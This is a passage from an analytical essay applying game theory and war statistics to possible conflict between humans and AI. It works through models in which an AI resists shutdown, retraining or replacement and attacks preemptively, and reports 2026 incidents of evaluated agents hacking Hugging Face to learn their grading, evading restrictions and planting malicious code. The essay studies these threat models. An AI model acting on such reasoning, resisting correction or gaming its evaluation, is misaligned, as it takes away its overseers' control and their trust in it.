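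An equal split in every round would give each side 5.5, while war gives each side 4.4. The AI would promise that split in the first round, but nobody could hold it to the promise once it became stronger, which is called a commitment problem. Researchers use the term "preventive war" for a war that a declining party starts for this reason, and some think Germany fought one in 1914 because it feared a stronger Russia. The rising party may also strike first if it expects such an attack.

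The result depends on how large and sudden the change is. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 80% instead of 90%, people could get up to 4.6 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. The AI's chance could also reach 90% without causing war if it rose slowly. For example, if it rose by four percentage points a round, from 50% in the first to 90% in the last, the AI could keep the peace by leaving people slightly more than 72% of the first round's resources, 66% of the second's, and so on down to 8% of the last's. With those shares, people would never gain by fighting.

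Goldstein expects sudden changes. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and AI systems that help to design their successors could speed up progress. But to win a war, a more intelligent model would also need machines, weapons and a power supply, which take time to build, so its military strength might grow more smoothly than its test scores.

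Some deals would change the balance of power. Suppose an AI with an even chance of winning a war agreed to an off-switch that cut its chance to 10%. Before the deal, it could insist on at least 40% of the resources. Afterwards, people could offer it 8%, whatever they had promised. An agreement to let the AI improve itself would create the same problem for people. Fearon made a similar point about the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next war.

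Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving one another. Limits that people could verify would remove much of the reason for a preventive war. Better tests of AI capabilities without such limits might strengthen that reason, because they could convince people that an AI was about to overtake them. People would then attack because they agreed with the AI about each side's odds in a war.

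### Why a war might have no limits

Wars between states usually have limits. The two sides may spare cities, keep the fighting inside one region, or avoid nuclear and chemical weapons, even without a signed agreement. Goldstein represents the choice with the following payoffs, where the first number in each pair is the AI's.

| | People fight a limited war | People fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
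| AI fights a limited war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| AI fights a total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side prefers a limited war if the other will also show restraint, but a total war if it won't. With these numbers, restraint is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to show restraint too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

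The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, which are choices that stand out to everyone. If several people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number without talking to each other, most say "one". In war, a coastline or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can serve as a focal point for limiting the fighting. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, because each can then respond to a violation in kind.

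An AI may have nothing that matches what people want to protect. It might have no civilians, since any copy could join the fighting, and no cities or farmland. Germs can't infect it. Its data centres may stand inside human cities, so people couldn't bomb them without killing other people. Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities deliberately, such as by giving AIs a territory like Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, that pairs each human city with a cluster of computers. The second idea suggests that the problem may be smaller than it looks, because an AI that needs its data centres as badly as people need their cities has something to lose.

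The lack of limits explains why a war might become terrible, but not why it would start, and could even make it less likely to start. In Goldstein's table, a limited war on both sides destroys 20% of the resources and a total war destroys 80%. With even odds, the prospect of a total war widens the bargaining range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. Even if both sides were certain of winning, they could then find a deal. The situation is most dangerous when both sides expect a limited war and then can't keep it limited.

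Goldstein also mentions causes that don't depend on rational calculation. AIs may make decisions so quickly that people make mistakes in rushing to respond. Leaders might also blame AIs for unemployment and start a war to distract voters, and better bargaining wouldn't prevent this because the leaders would want the war itself. Some scholars think Argentina's government invaded the Falklands in 1982 to create a similar distraction.

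### A game in which both sides attack

In the bargaining model, the two sides can offer each other any division, but under current law an AI can't make a binding offer, because it is its owner's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this pushes both sides towards violence. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the army would take the owner's side, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

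Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone ("ignores" it). Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals. For people, that includes switching the AI off or retraining it. The AI's payoff is again listed first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

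If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it should attack whatever people do, and people should attack for the same reasons. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side's best move leaves both with 1,000, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help. It already expects people to shut it down, so it has nothing more to lose.

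Salib and Goldstein note that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. But that order is a strong assumption, because it requires a surprise attack to leave the attacker better off than peace would. If there are 6,000 units to fight over and war destroys a fifth of them, the winner gets 4,800. An attacker would need more than a 62.5% chance of winning to expect more than 3,000, half the original total. An AGI with only a few data centres might not have such good odds, in which case it would prefer to be left alone. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

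### Would a right not to be shut down help?

An obvious remedy is to promise AIs that nobody will delete them or change their goals, though owners could still make them work all day on human projects. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the game with this right, an AI that obeys while people exploit it gets 1,500 instead of nothing, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. There is no war in this version, because the AI prefers obeying to the 1,000 it would get from a war, and people prefer exploiting it to the 3,000 they would get from leaving it alone.

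This peace is fragile. The right has to transfer more than 1,000 to the AI, or the AI will rebel. It also has to leave people with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AI, and the AI could then gain by attacking them while they left it alone. Starting from 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer can work, because even 1,000 would leave people with only 2,999.

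The AI also has to believe that people will keep their promise. People would lose whatever the AI gained from the right, so they would be tempted to repeal it later. If they expected the AI to become stronger, they would also have a motive for preventive war.

The argument assumes that people lose exactly as much from protecting the AI as the AI gains, which may be wrong. Storing a switched-off AI's files costs very little, but an AI that hoped to run again might value it highly. If a right reduced people's payoff by 500 and raised the AI's by 1,100, that right would keep the peace even when a surprise attack was worth 3,999. An AI that wanted to act now, however, might care little about being stored.

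### An AI that fights only to stay on

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI for which such a promise would be enough. The AI earns 1 unit of reward in each round while it is running. In every round, people shut it down with probability q. It can end this risk for good by taking over, which costs it C units and one round's reward. It values each round's reward at γ times the reward of the round before, so a γ close to 1 means that it is patient. Its gain from taking over immediately is

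γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − q)) − C

If an AI earns one unit of reward per round, values each round's reward at 99% of the previous round's (γ = 0.99), and faces a 1% chance of shutdown each round while it cooperates (q = 1%), it would expect a discounted total of 99 units after a takeover and 50.25 units from cooperating until people shut it down. The AI would therefore take over if its losses from doing so were less than 48.75 units, or nearly 49 rounds of reward.

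| Patience (γ) | Risk of shutdown per round (q) | Most the AI would pay to take over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.90 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.90 | 1% | It would not take over even at no cost |
| 0.50 | 50% | It would not take over even at no cost |

The two middle rows show how precautions could backfire. An AI with a patience of 0.90 has no reason to fight when the risk of shutdown is 1%, but it does if nervous people raise the risk to 10%. Saklakov argues that peace can't last if the AI would lose nothing by fighting, because people who understood this would try to shut it down first.

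If q is zero, taking over always leaves the AI worse off, because it incurs losses to gain protection it doesn't need. A credible promise never to shut it down would therefore remove its only motive for war. The AI in Salib and Goldstein's model would still have a motive, because it also wants the resources that people use. Which model fits better depends on whether the AI's goal is insatiable.

Saklakov's model probably exaggerates the danger by assuming that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt could fail, and failure meant immediate shutdown, an AI with a patience of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per round would need about a 51% chance of success to make attacking worthwhile, even if attacking itself carried no penalty. The model also leaves out bargaining, so the AI can't offer to work in exchange for a lower risk of shutdown. Saklakov's theorem that an aligned AI never attacks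 adds little, because the model represents alignment as an enormous penalty for attacking.

### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein think a different set of rights would work better. They would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. These rights are meant to make peace more valuable to both sides, instead of only making war less attractive to the AI.

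An ordinary sale shows how a bargain can fail when nobody enforces it. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. Without courts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5, and the seller gets nothing. Each therefore expects the other to cheat, and no sale takes place. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, both sides end up with 2 when one cheats, so each does best by keeping the bargain.

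A contract between people and an AI couldn't rule out war, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AI destroyed humanity. But they could make many small contracts. People might sell the AI an hour of computing power in exchange for help with a vaccine, then do the same again the next day. If each side earned 3 units per trade, it would have 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

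The sum works only if both sides are patient. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if a party values each trade at 99% of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 300 to it. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, that percentage has to be above 99.94%. This may not be a serious problem if trade is fast, because an AI that made thousands of trades a day would barely discount from one to the next.

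A more serious problem is that trade might end. If the AI expected people to have nothing left to sell after another 1,000 trades, the rest of the series would be worth 3,000 and an attack would be worth 5,000. People could work this out too, and would want to attack before the AI did. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack just before it. Each would then plan to attack before the other's planned attack, and so on back to the first day. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation depends on having no known final round.

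They expect comparative advantage to keep people useful for a long time but, like Smith, make an exception for an AI that is short of energy. Mohseni's limit on exchange also applies, so trade could continue but leave people poorer than they were before AI.

Even when trade is worth more than war, peace isn't guaranteed. The game is then a stag hunt, in which a side that expects an attack should still attack. The more trade is worth, the less trust a side needs in order to cooperate. If lasting trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side should cooperate only if it is at least 91% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant these rights early, while AIs are still weak and people could get more by exploiting them. That would give the AIs some reason to believe that people's commitment is sincere.

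Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but none of the groups studied could copy its workers or expect to stop needing the other within a few years, as AIs might.

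### The case for legal freedom

Some advocates of legal freedom for AI start by considering a misaligned AI that is much too weak to defeat humanity. Its owner can retrain it or switch it off at any time. If it admits that its goals differ from its owner's, it will probably lose them, so it has a strong reason to hide them or escape. If people discover this, they will watch it more closely, which will force it to deceive them more cleverly.

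Advocates of letting AIs keep their earnings argue that an AI with this freedom would have less to hide. If it wanted paperclips, it could get a job and buy some. Stealing them would risk imprisonment or deactivation, and then it would get no more. They add that people would lose little by granting this freedom if the AI turned out to share their goals, since it could give its earnings away. They would still keep some controls and wouldn't grant every freedom an AI asked for.

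Critics reply that a misaligned AI will look for profitable ways to break whatever laws exist. An AI that is allowed to own property but forbidden to start epidemics could still gain from an epidemic, because it can't fall ill. Suppose it owns 100 units, would own 200 after a secret attack, and would lose everything if the police caught it. With a 40% chance of getting caught, it would expect to have 120 units on average after attacking, so it attacks. To deter it, the chance of getting caught would have to be above 50%.

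People couldn't easily prevent such an attack by bargaining, either. If an AI announced its plan and asked for money to call it off, people would know whom to arrest. The AI could profit from the attack only by keeping it secret, so it couldn't sell a promise not to attack. The bargaining model leaves out such cases because it assumes that each side knows whom it is dealing with.

The critics also doubt that laws made for humans would restrain AIs. Most people never seriously plan a murder or a fraud, even when they might get away with it, because they care what others think of them. A society in which hardly anyone cared about this would have to worry about its police, judges and soldiers as much as its criminals. Advocates answer that many such motives come from culture, which developed because cooperation benefited people, and that AIs facing the same problems might develop similar habits.

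They also argue that AIs would want secure property to protect themselves from one another. Every AI will eventually face newer and better ones, so it has a reason to defend laws that protect owners who can no longer compete. Similarly, workers don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because they expect to be old themselves. This is a reasonable argument for laws that protect AIs, but a weaker one for laws that also protect people, because AIs could agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's. Human societies have often protected some owners and dispossessed others.

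### When rights could make a later war worse

An AI with property could also buy weapons, influence or better computers. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might help a moderately powerful AI become too powerful for people to defeat. They don't think rights would make war more likely, because in their model war is practically certain without rights. The danger is that rights would delay the war until the AI was stronger.

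Suppose people have a 40% chance of losing a war with an AI today, but would have a 95% chance of losing one after the AI had grown rich. If war is certain unless the AI is granted rights, granting them makes defeat less likely as long as the chance of a later war is below 42%. But if people could control the AI without granting it rights, well enough that the chance of war was only 30%, the overall risk of defeat would be 12%. Rights would then reduce that risk only if the chance of a later war was below about 13%. Much of the disagreement about AI rights therefore depends on how well control would work without them.

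To slow the shift in power, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AIs' rights. AIs could improve themselves only with human oversight, couldn't invest in weapons, and would have to report how they used their computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose its money or its right to trade. These penalties would give AIs a reason to obey the law that they don't have now, but only while they value their property and trade more than what they could gain by breaking the rules.

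Salib and Goldstein would also withhold some rights that people have. A general right to privacy would make an AI's strength harder to judge, and a right to reproduce could let one AI become millions. They take no firm position on political rights. Goldstein's earlier paper is more favourable to them, and suggests making AIs citizens of democracies or helping them build their own democratic state, because democracies have rarely fought each other. But a democracy might not last long if its voters could copy themselves.

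People could also try to keep war damaging to the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI tried to take over. People can do without such chips more easily than an AI can. In the bargaining model, this would raise d and widen the range of possible deals. But the system would take time to build, and an AI that saw it coming would have its own reason to start a preventive war.

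## Why might conflict with AI be an extension of human conflict?

Fearon built the bargaining model to explain wars between states, and Goldstein could apply it to AI without changing the mathematics. If the same causes explain both kinds of war, AI may add little to the danger that people already pose to one another. Four arguments support this view. One is that AI systems act for people, so their conflicts are human conflicts. Another is that every generation gives way to successors with different values, whether human or machine. A third is that human values could be as incompatible with one another as with AI's values. The last relies on the record of human war, which researchers use to estimate how bad the next war could be.

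### Do AI systems only fight for their owners?

If AI, like a drone, has only the goals people give it, then every conflict involving AI is a conflict between people. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) fears AI's effects on these conflicts more than AI itself, and worries about some people using it "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known name in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to matter a great deal, as electricity and the internet did. But they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", as they say Bostrom's work does.

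Events in 2026 tested the argument. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Others communicated through an old wiki despite restrictions, or attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) open *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* with these incidents and seek a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers.

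Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, sees nothing new in such incidents. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blames OpenAI for badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, and calls the incidents "totally preventable". At a press event in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that AI improves too gradually for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly.

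Even if LeCun is right about whom to blame, that doesn't settle whose conflict it was. If a tiger escapes through a badly built fence, the zoo is at fault, but the visitors still have to deal with the tiger. OpenAI had no dispute with Hugging Face. It asked its agents to do well on a test, and they chose to attack Hugging Face, which OpenAI hadn't asked for and didn't want. The AI that empties a reservoir to meet a delivery target is misaligned in the same way.

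A better version of the argument is that people can keep AI under control even if it is misaligned. AI Futures' *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes this view to Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes it. If control worked, most conflicts involving AI would still be between people, because an AI that couldn't act on its own goals would serve only its owner. But the controls would have to be extremely reliable. If a company ran a million agents a day and its sandbox failed once in every million runs, an agent would escape about once a day. The controls would also have to improve as agents became more capable, and LeCun's remark about how smart AI is today is not evidence that they will.

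For now, the argument fits most of the evidence. The disputes over electricity prices are between people, and people decide where to send armed drones. The Hugging Face attack is an exception, but a small one, because the agents were trying to get a better score rather than physical resources such as a power station.

### Does every generation lose control to the next?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that future AIs may have values of their own, but doubts that this makes them a new kind of threat. In *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), he argues that much of what people dread about AI is what they would dread about their distant descendants. A villager from 1500 would be appalled by much of modern religion, marriage and politics, yet few people now wish that someone had stopped the villager's descendants from taking over.

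Small changes in values add up over many generations. Nobody can really measure what share of their parents' values people keep, but suppose it is 90%. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, only about 12% of the original values would be left. An AI that shared 12% of today's values would be no stranger to us than the people living then, though it would arrive sooner.

Hanson therefore cares more about shared law than shared values. *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. The retirees have little work to offer, so they need neighbours who respect their property, but those neighbours needn't share their religion or taste in music. Robots would need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws protected people, people could live comfortably in a world they found very odd.

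This argument is a good reply to people who fear AI only because it would make the future strange, but it is less convincing to those who fear losing their homes. The villager from 1500 would have been dead by 1600 regardless of who came next. If AI took over in 20 years, most of the people it displaced would still be alive and would need food, land and heating. Human successors also have human bodies, so they have their own reasons to keep the air breathable and the farms working, however much their values change.

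Law can't fully replace shared values either, because the AIs' laws might protect only AIs. American property law before 1865, for example, was well enforced, and it protected slaveholders' claims to own other people.

Preventing change is also dangerous, because a generation that wanted to fix its successors' values permanently would need more power over them than parents have ever had over their children. Hanson's argument is strongest against attempts to do this, but it doesn't show that people should accept a rapid transfer of power to AIs whose respect for law nobody has tested.

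### What if other people's values are dangerous too?

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values are fragile, meaning that if a superintelligence pursued values that were almost right but lacked one important part, the result could be nearly worthless to people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) why this reasoning should apply only to AI, since people's values also differ from one another. If small differences in values lead to enormous differences in outcomes when someone very powerful pursues those values to the limit, each person has a reason to fear anyone else having that much power.

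The title refers to what Carlsmith calls Yudkowsky's "deep atheism", a refusal to trust that nature or intelligence tends towards goodness. An even deeper atheist would not automatically trust other people's hearts either.

In a simple example, two people, Ana and Ben, share a world with 100 units of resources, each of which can produce one unit of either happiness or variety. Ana wants both and scores the world by multiplying the two amounts, so her best world has 50 units of each and scores 2,500. Ben cares only about happiness and spends his whole share on it. Ana spends hers in whatever way raises her score most.

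| Ben's share of the resources | Ana's score, as a share of her best possible world |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% |

As long as Ben has no more than half the resources, their disagreement makes no difference to Ana, because she can supply the variety he neglects. If he has everything, the world has no value to her, even though he is not malicious and wants one of the two things she wants.

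One reply is that human values are closer together than the example suggests. Yudkowsky has emphasised that people have brains of the same basic design, so many of their disagreements might disappear if they knew more and thought for longer, whereas an AI's values could come from a completely different process. Carlsmith objects that someone who distrusts everything else needs a good reason to count on this agreement. Even after long reflection, some people want a universe filled with as much pleasure as possible, which others would find horrifying.

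Another reply is that no person has ever been in the position described in the last row of the table, because every human ruler has needed other people to carry out orders, which gave those people some leverage. This is true, but a person with an obedient superintelligence might not need anyone else. Carlsmith's comparison therefore suggests that the danger comes partly from giving any one party too much power, and that aligning an AI with a single person would leave everyone else with much of the risk.

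The more AI's values turn out to differ from human values, the less the comparison with human conflict reduces the special fear of AI. If Ben would keep 10% of the world as Ana wanted it and an AI would keep none, Ana has good reason to prefer Ben, though she should want neither to rule alone.

### How often do people fight over resources?

Of the four arguments, only the one from history has much data behind it. If AI and people came into conflict over energy or materials, the closest precedents might be human wars over resources. Researchers disagree about how common those wars are.

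In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner studied conflict between neighbouring countries since the Second World War. They found that two neighbours were more likely to come into conflict if at least one had oil, especially if the oilfields lay close to the border. When both had oil, conflict was more likely if one country's fields were much nearer to the border than the other's. This fits the bargaining model, because an attacker can capture a field beside the border without conquering the whole country.

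In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan linked oil to between a quarter and a half of interstate wars since 1973. But seizing oil was only one of the eight ways he found that it can contribute to war. Oil income can also protect an aggressive leader from opposition at home or pay for foreign rebels, and other states may have a reason to intervene when one country might dominate the oil market.

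Emily Meierding goes further in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), arguing that states don't start major wars to grab oil. Invasion can wreck the wells, the local population may resist, other countries may retaliate, and oil companies may refuse to invest in stolen fields. She argues that even in famous cases such as Japan's attack on the Dutch East Indies and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, leaders acted out of fear for their survival and not simply out of greed for oil.

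These findings differ partly because the studies ask different questions. Caselli and colleagues include many clashes that stopped short of war, Colgan counts indirect causes, and Meierding asks whether the desire for oil was enough to start a major war. Together they suggest that scarcity alone rarely causes a large war between states. Resources matter more when one side can take them easily or when they change the balance of power.

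That is mildly reassuring about AI, with two caveats. First, an AI's equivalent of an oilfield beside the border might be the data centre and power station it already runs on. Second, most of the deterrents Meierding describes come from people, including the workers who run the wells, the companies that invest and the foreign governments that retaliate. A more independent AI would have less to fear from workers and investors.

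### How large could a war become?

Most wars are small compared with the worst ones. The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed about 16.6 million, according to data in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025). These counts leave out most civilian deaths, so the full death tolls are higher.

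In the 1940s, the scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law. This means that making a war ten times larger always divides its probability by the same number, whether deaths rise from 10,000 to 100,000 or from 10 million to 100 million. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates how strange this is by supposing that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 1.7 metres. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

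Clauset tested Richardson's idea on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. A power law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. For a war in this group, the probability of killing at least x people is

P(x) = (x / 7,061)^(−0.53)

Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes a war about 3.4 times less likely. Eight billion, roughly the number of people alive, is 1.13 million times 7,061, so the formula gives a war in this group about a 6 in 10,000 chance of killing that many people. Only 51 of the 95 wars were in the group, so the chance for any war is about 3.3 in 10,000.

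The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached almost the same figure in *Only the Dead* (2019), which gives each war at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of causing eight billion battle deaths. A later forecast used this to estimate the chance that a war would wipe out humanity before 2100. The forecaster doubled Braumoeller's figure to 6 in 10,000 because wars also kill civilians. If states kept starting a war every two years, there would be about 38 in the next 77 years, and the chance that at least one caused extinction would be 2.3%.

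But war may have become less likely since 1945, perhaps because of nuclear deterrence or trade. The forecaster also considered a scenario in which wars are 80% rarer and each is half as likely to cause extinction, which lowers the risk before 2100 to 0.23%.

To weigh the two possibilities, the forecaster began with 65% confidence that the risk of war between great powers hadn't changed. At the historical rate of about two such wars per century, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years was only 21%. At a rate 80% lower, it would have been 73%. Since no such war had occurred in that time, the forecaster lowered their confidence in an unchanged risk to 35%. The risk of extinction before 2100 is then 0.35 × 2.3% + 0.65 × 0.23%, or just under 1%.

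Five experienced forecasters who reviewed this estimate put the risk at 0.1%. They doubted that the power law would hold for the largest wars, because killing everyone in a war seems very hard.

### Why the choice of curve decides the answer

A critic of the 1% estimate used similar data to get a far lower one. The critic measured the share of the world's population that died in war each year from 1816 to 2014 and looked only at the worst tenth of those years. A power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, almost identical to the 0.0124% implied by the earlier forecast. But the critic also fitted many other kinds of curve, and the median result from the 100 that fitted best was about 6 in 100 trillion per year, roughly two billion times lower.

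Both results depend on events far outside the data. In the worst year on record, war killed combatants amounting to 0.15% of the world's population. If it killed as many civilians, the total was 0.3%. Extinction would kill more than 300 times that share, and data from past wars can't establish which curve is right at that size.

For example, suppose we multiply a power law's probabilities by e^(−x/3%) to make a second curve, where x is the share of the population that dies in a year. At 0.3%, the second curve is less than 10% below the first. Two centuries of data wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish them. At 100%, the second curve is 300 trillion times lower.

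The true curve probably drops below a power law at some point. A power law implies that a war is as likely to grow from 8 billion deaths to 80 billion as from 800 million to 8 billion, but there aren't 80 billion people to kill. Nobody knows where the drop begins, and it could be anywhere from just above the death toll of the Second World War to the death of almost everyone. An informal review of seven works that fitted power laws to war deaths found that only two had tested other curves, and both found others that fitted well.

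How the critic combined the curves matters as much as the curves themselves. If nine curves give no risk of extinction and a tenth gives 1%, the median is zero but the mean is 0.1%. For the critic's 100 curves, the mean is 0.132% per year, which would add up to almost 10% over 77 years.

| Method | Chance that war causes extinction, per year |
|---|---|
| Mean of the 100 best-fitting curves | 0.132% |
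| Forecast based on Braumoeller's power law | 0.0124% |
| Power law fitted to the worst tenth of years, 1816–2014 | 0.0122% |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | about 6 in 100 trillion |

People who favour the mean argue that, if the data can't show which curve is right, most of the risk comes from the possibility that one of the high-risk curves is. The critic replies that the low-risk curves barely affect the mean. The high-risk curves are also implausible in one respect, because the yearly risk can reach 0.0122% only if a war that killed a tenth of humanity in one year would have at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. The original forecaster found this persuasive, and suggested that the 1% estimate might be about ten times too high.

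The critic later repeated the exercise with older data, using estimates of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, but the results still depended on which curve and which years were used. In the first analysis, the power law gave a risk of 0.0122% per year, while a more flexible curve that can bend downwards gave zero. In the second, which fitted the worst tenth of years with the same software, the power law gave zero and the flexible curve gave 0.035%. The critic thought the flexible curve fitted badly this time and tried the power law on different numbers of years. The worst 48% of years gave about 0.012% again, and the worst 32 years gave 9 in a trillion.

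### Are past wars a guide to future ones?

The forecaster also objected that the critic's figure is too small to believe. A yearly chance of 6 in 100 trillion means one extinction in about 15 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The world has over 12,000 nuclear warheads, research on biological weapons continues, and armies want autonomous weapons. Someone who started from such a low figure would need an almost impossible amount of evidence before taking any of these seriously. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that violence has declined, as writing in 2012 that a war with a billion deaths was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

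The forecaster also objected that technology changes how large a war can get. The Second World War was so deadly partly because of bombers, machine guns and a more connected world, and weapons have changed again since. If so, wars from the 1820s are poor evidence about wars in the 2030s. The forecaster also disliked counting deaths by year instead of by war, because one terrible year of a long war makes another such year more likely.

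The critic answered that better weapons have often come with better defences, and that the share of humanity killed in conflicts has not clearly risen over six centuries. The area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. The critic also called the risk estimate a starting point that could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Clauset tested whether 95 past wars could be treated as draws from one unchanging distribution, and they appear to be consistent with one. Even the relative peace after 1940, with only five large wars in 64 years, is unremarkable, because a model with constant risk produces a stretch at least that peaceful 62% of the time. The same model gives a 43% chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War. The peace would have to last about another 100 years to show that the risk had fallen.

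This is weaker support for constant risk than it may appear, because there have been so few large wars that the test can rule out a dramatic change since 1945 but not a moderate one. Clauset calls the apparent stability a mystery, given how much populations, states and weapons have changed, and suggests it could be a coincidence, with more war in some regions offsetting less in Europe.

Extending the pattern into the distant future is more speculative. If nothing changes, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, according to an interview with Clauset in Nautilus, with a 5% chance of such a war in under 400 years and a 5% chance that it takes more than 11,000. When the critic asked for comments on the first analysis, Clauset replied that it was questionable to assume an unchanging distribution over such long periods, and that estimates of extinction made this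 way were fun but not science.

Research on how wars grow may be more useful for thinking about AI. Clauset and colleagues examined yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that large wars usually become large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each further year a war continues, its yearly death toll has about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of growing at least tenfold.

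Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, but wars between states remain as likely to escalate as to subside. Clauset and colleagues suggest that states can keep raising taxes, conscripting soldiers and drawing in allies, while rebels run out of people and equipment. A war with AI could resemble either kind. A few escaped agents would have even fewer resources than most rebels, but an AI that controlled factories and could copy itself might be able to keep escalating as a state does, or faster.

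The same study supports part of Goldstein's argument. If wars happened mainly because each side misjudged the other's strength, fighting should reveal how strong each side is and make wars subside. Since wars escalate about as often as they subside, Clauset and colleagues think commitment problems may play a larger role. A rapidly improving AI would make commitment problems worse.

### Does the record of war include AI?

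A reader asked the critic whether the same method could prove that AI is harmless. Someone could count deaths from cars and factory machines, find that they amount to a tiny share of the population, and conclude that machines will never wipe out humanity. The critic agreed that this would be a mistake, because advanced AI is more like a new species than like a car. A better comparison might be the many species that died out after a competitor arrived.

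The critic still thinks past wars are strong evidence against extinction in a war fought with AI. But the critic said it would make no sense to put the risk of extinction from AI as low as 6 in 100 trillion per year, and that the possibility of AI killing everyone belongs under AI risk, not great-power war.

That remark leaves much of the argument from history unproven. The historical record can help estimate how dangerous people are to one another, including when they use AI as a weapon. But it includes no war against an AI acting for itself, so it can't show that such an AI would add little to the danger.

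A lower estimate of the extinction risk from human war makes AI's possible contribution to the total look larger. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction from a misaligned AI is one in a million. If the yearly risk from human war is 0.0122%, AI raises the total by less than 1%. If the risk from war is 6 in 100 trillion, the risk from AI is more than 16 million times as large and makes up almost all of the combined risk.

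## What would make conflict with AI different from a human war?

Every recorded war has had people on both sides, so some people would have survived even if the victors had killed the entire enemy population. Human victors also need the same air, food and climate as the people they defeat. They have usually wanted workers and taxpayers, and they have relied on soldiers who could refuse to fight and who took a generation to replace. An AI fighting for its own goals might escape all these limits, though some would constrain it for much longer than others.

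### Air, food and climate

In September 1915, near Loos, France, the British army released chlorine gas towards the German lines, and some of it drifted back onto British soldiers. Anyone who uses a weapon that harms human bodies runs a similar risk. A government that spread a deadly disease could lose its own citizens to it, and one that caused a nuclear winter would have to live through the famine too.

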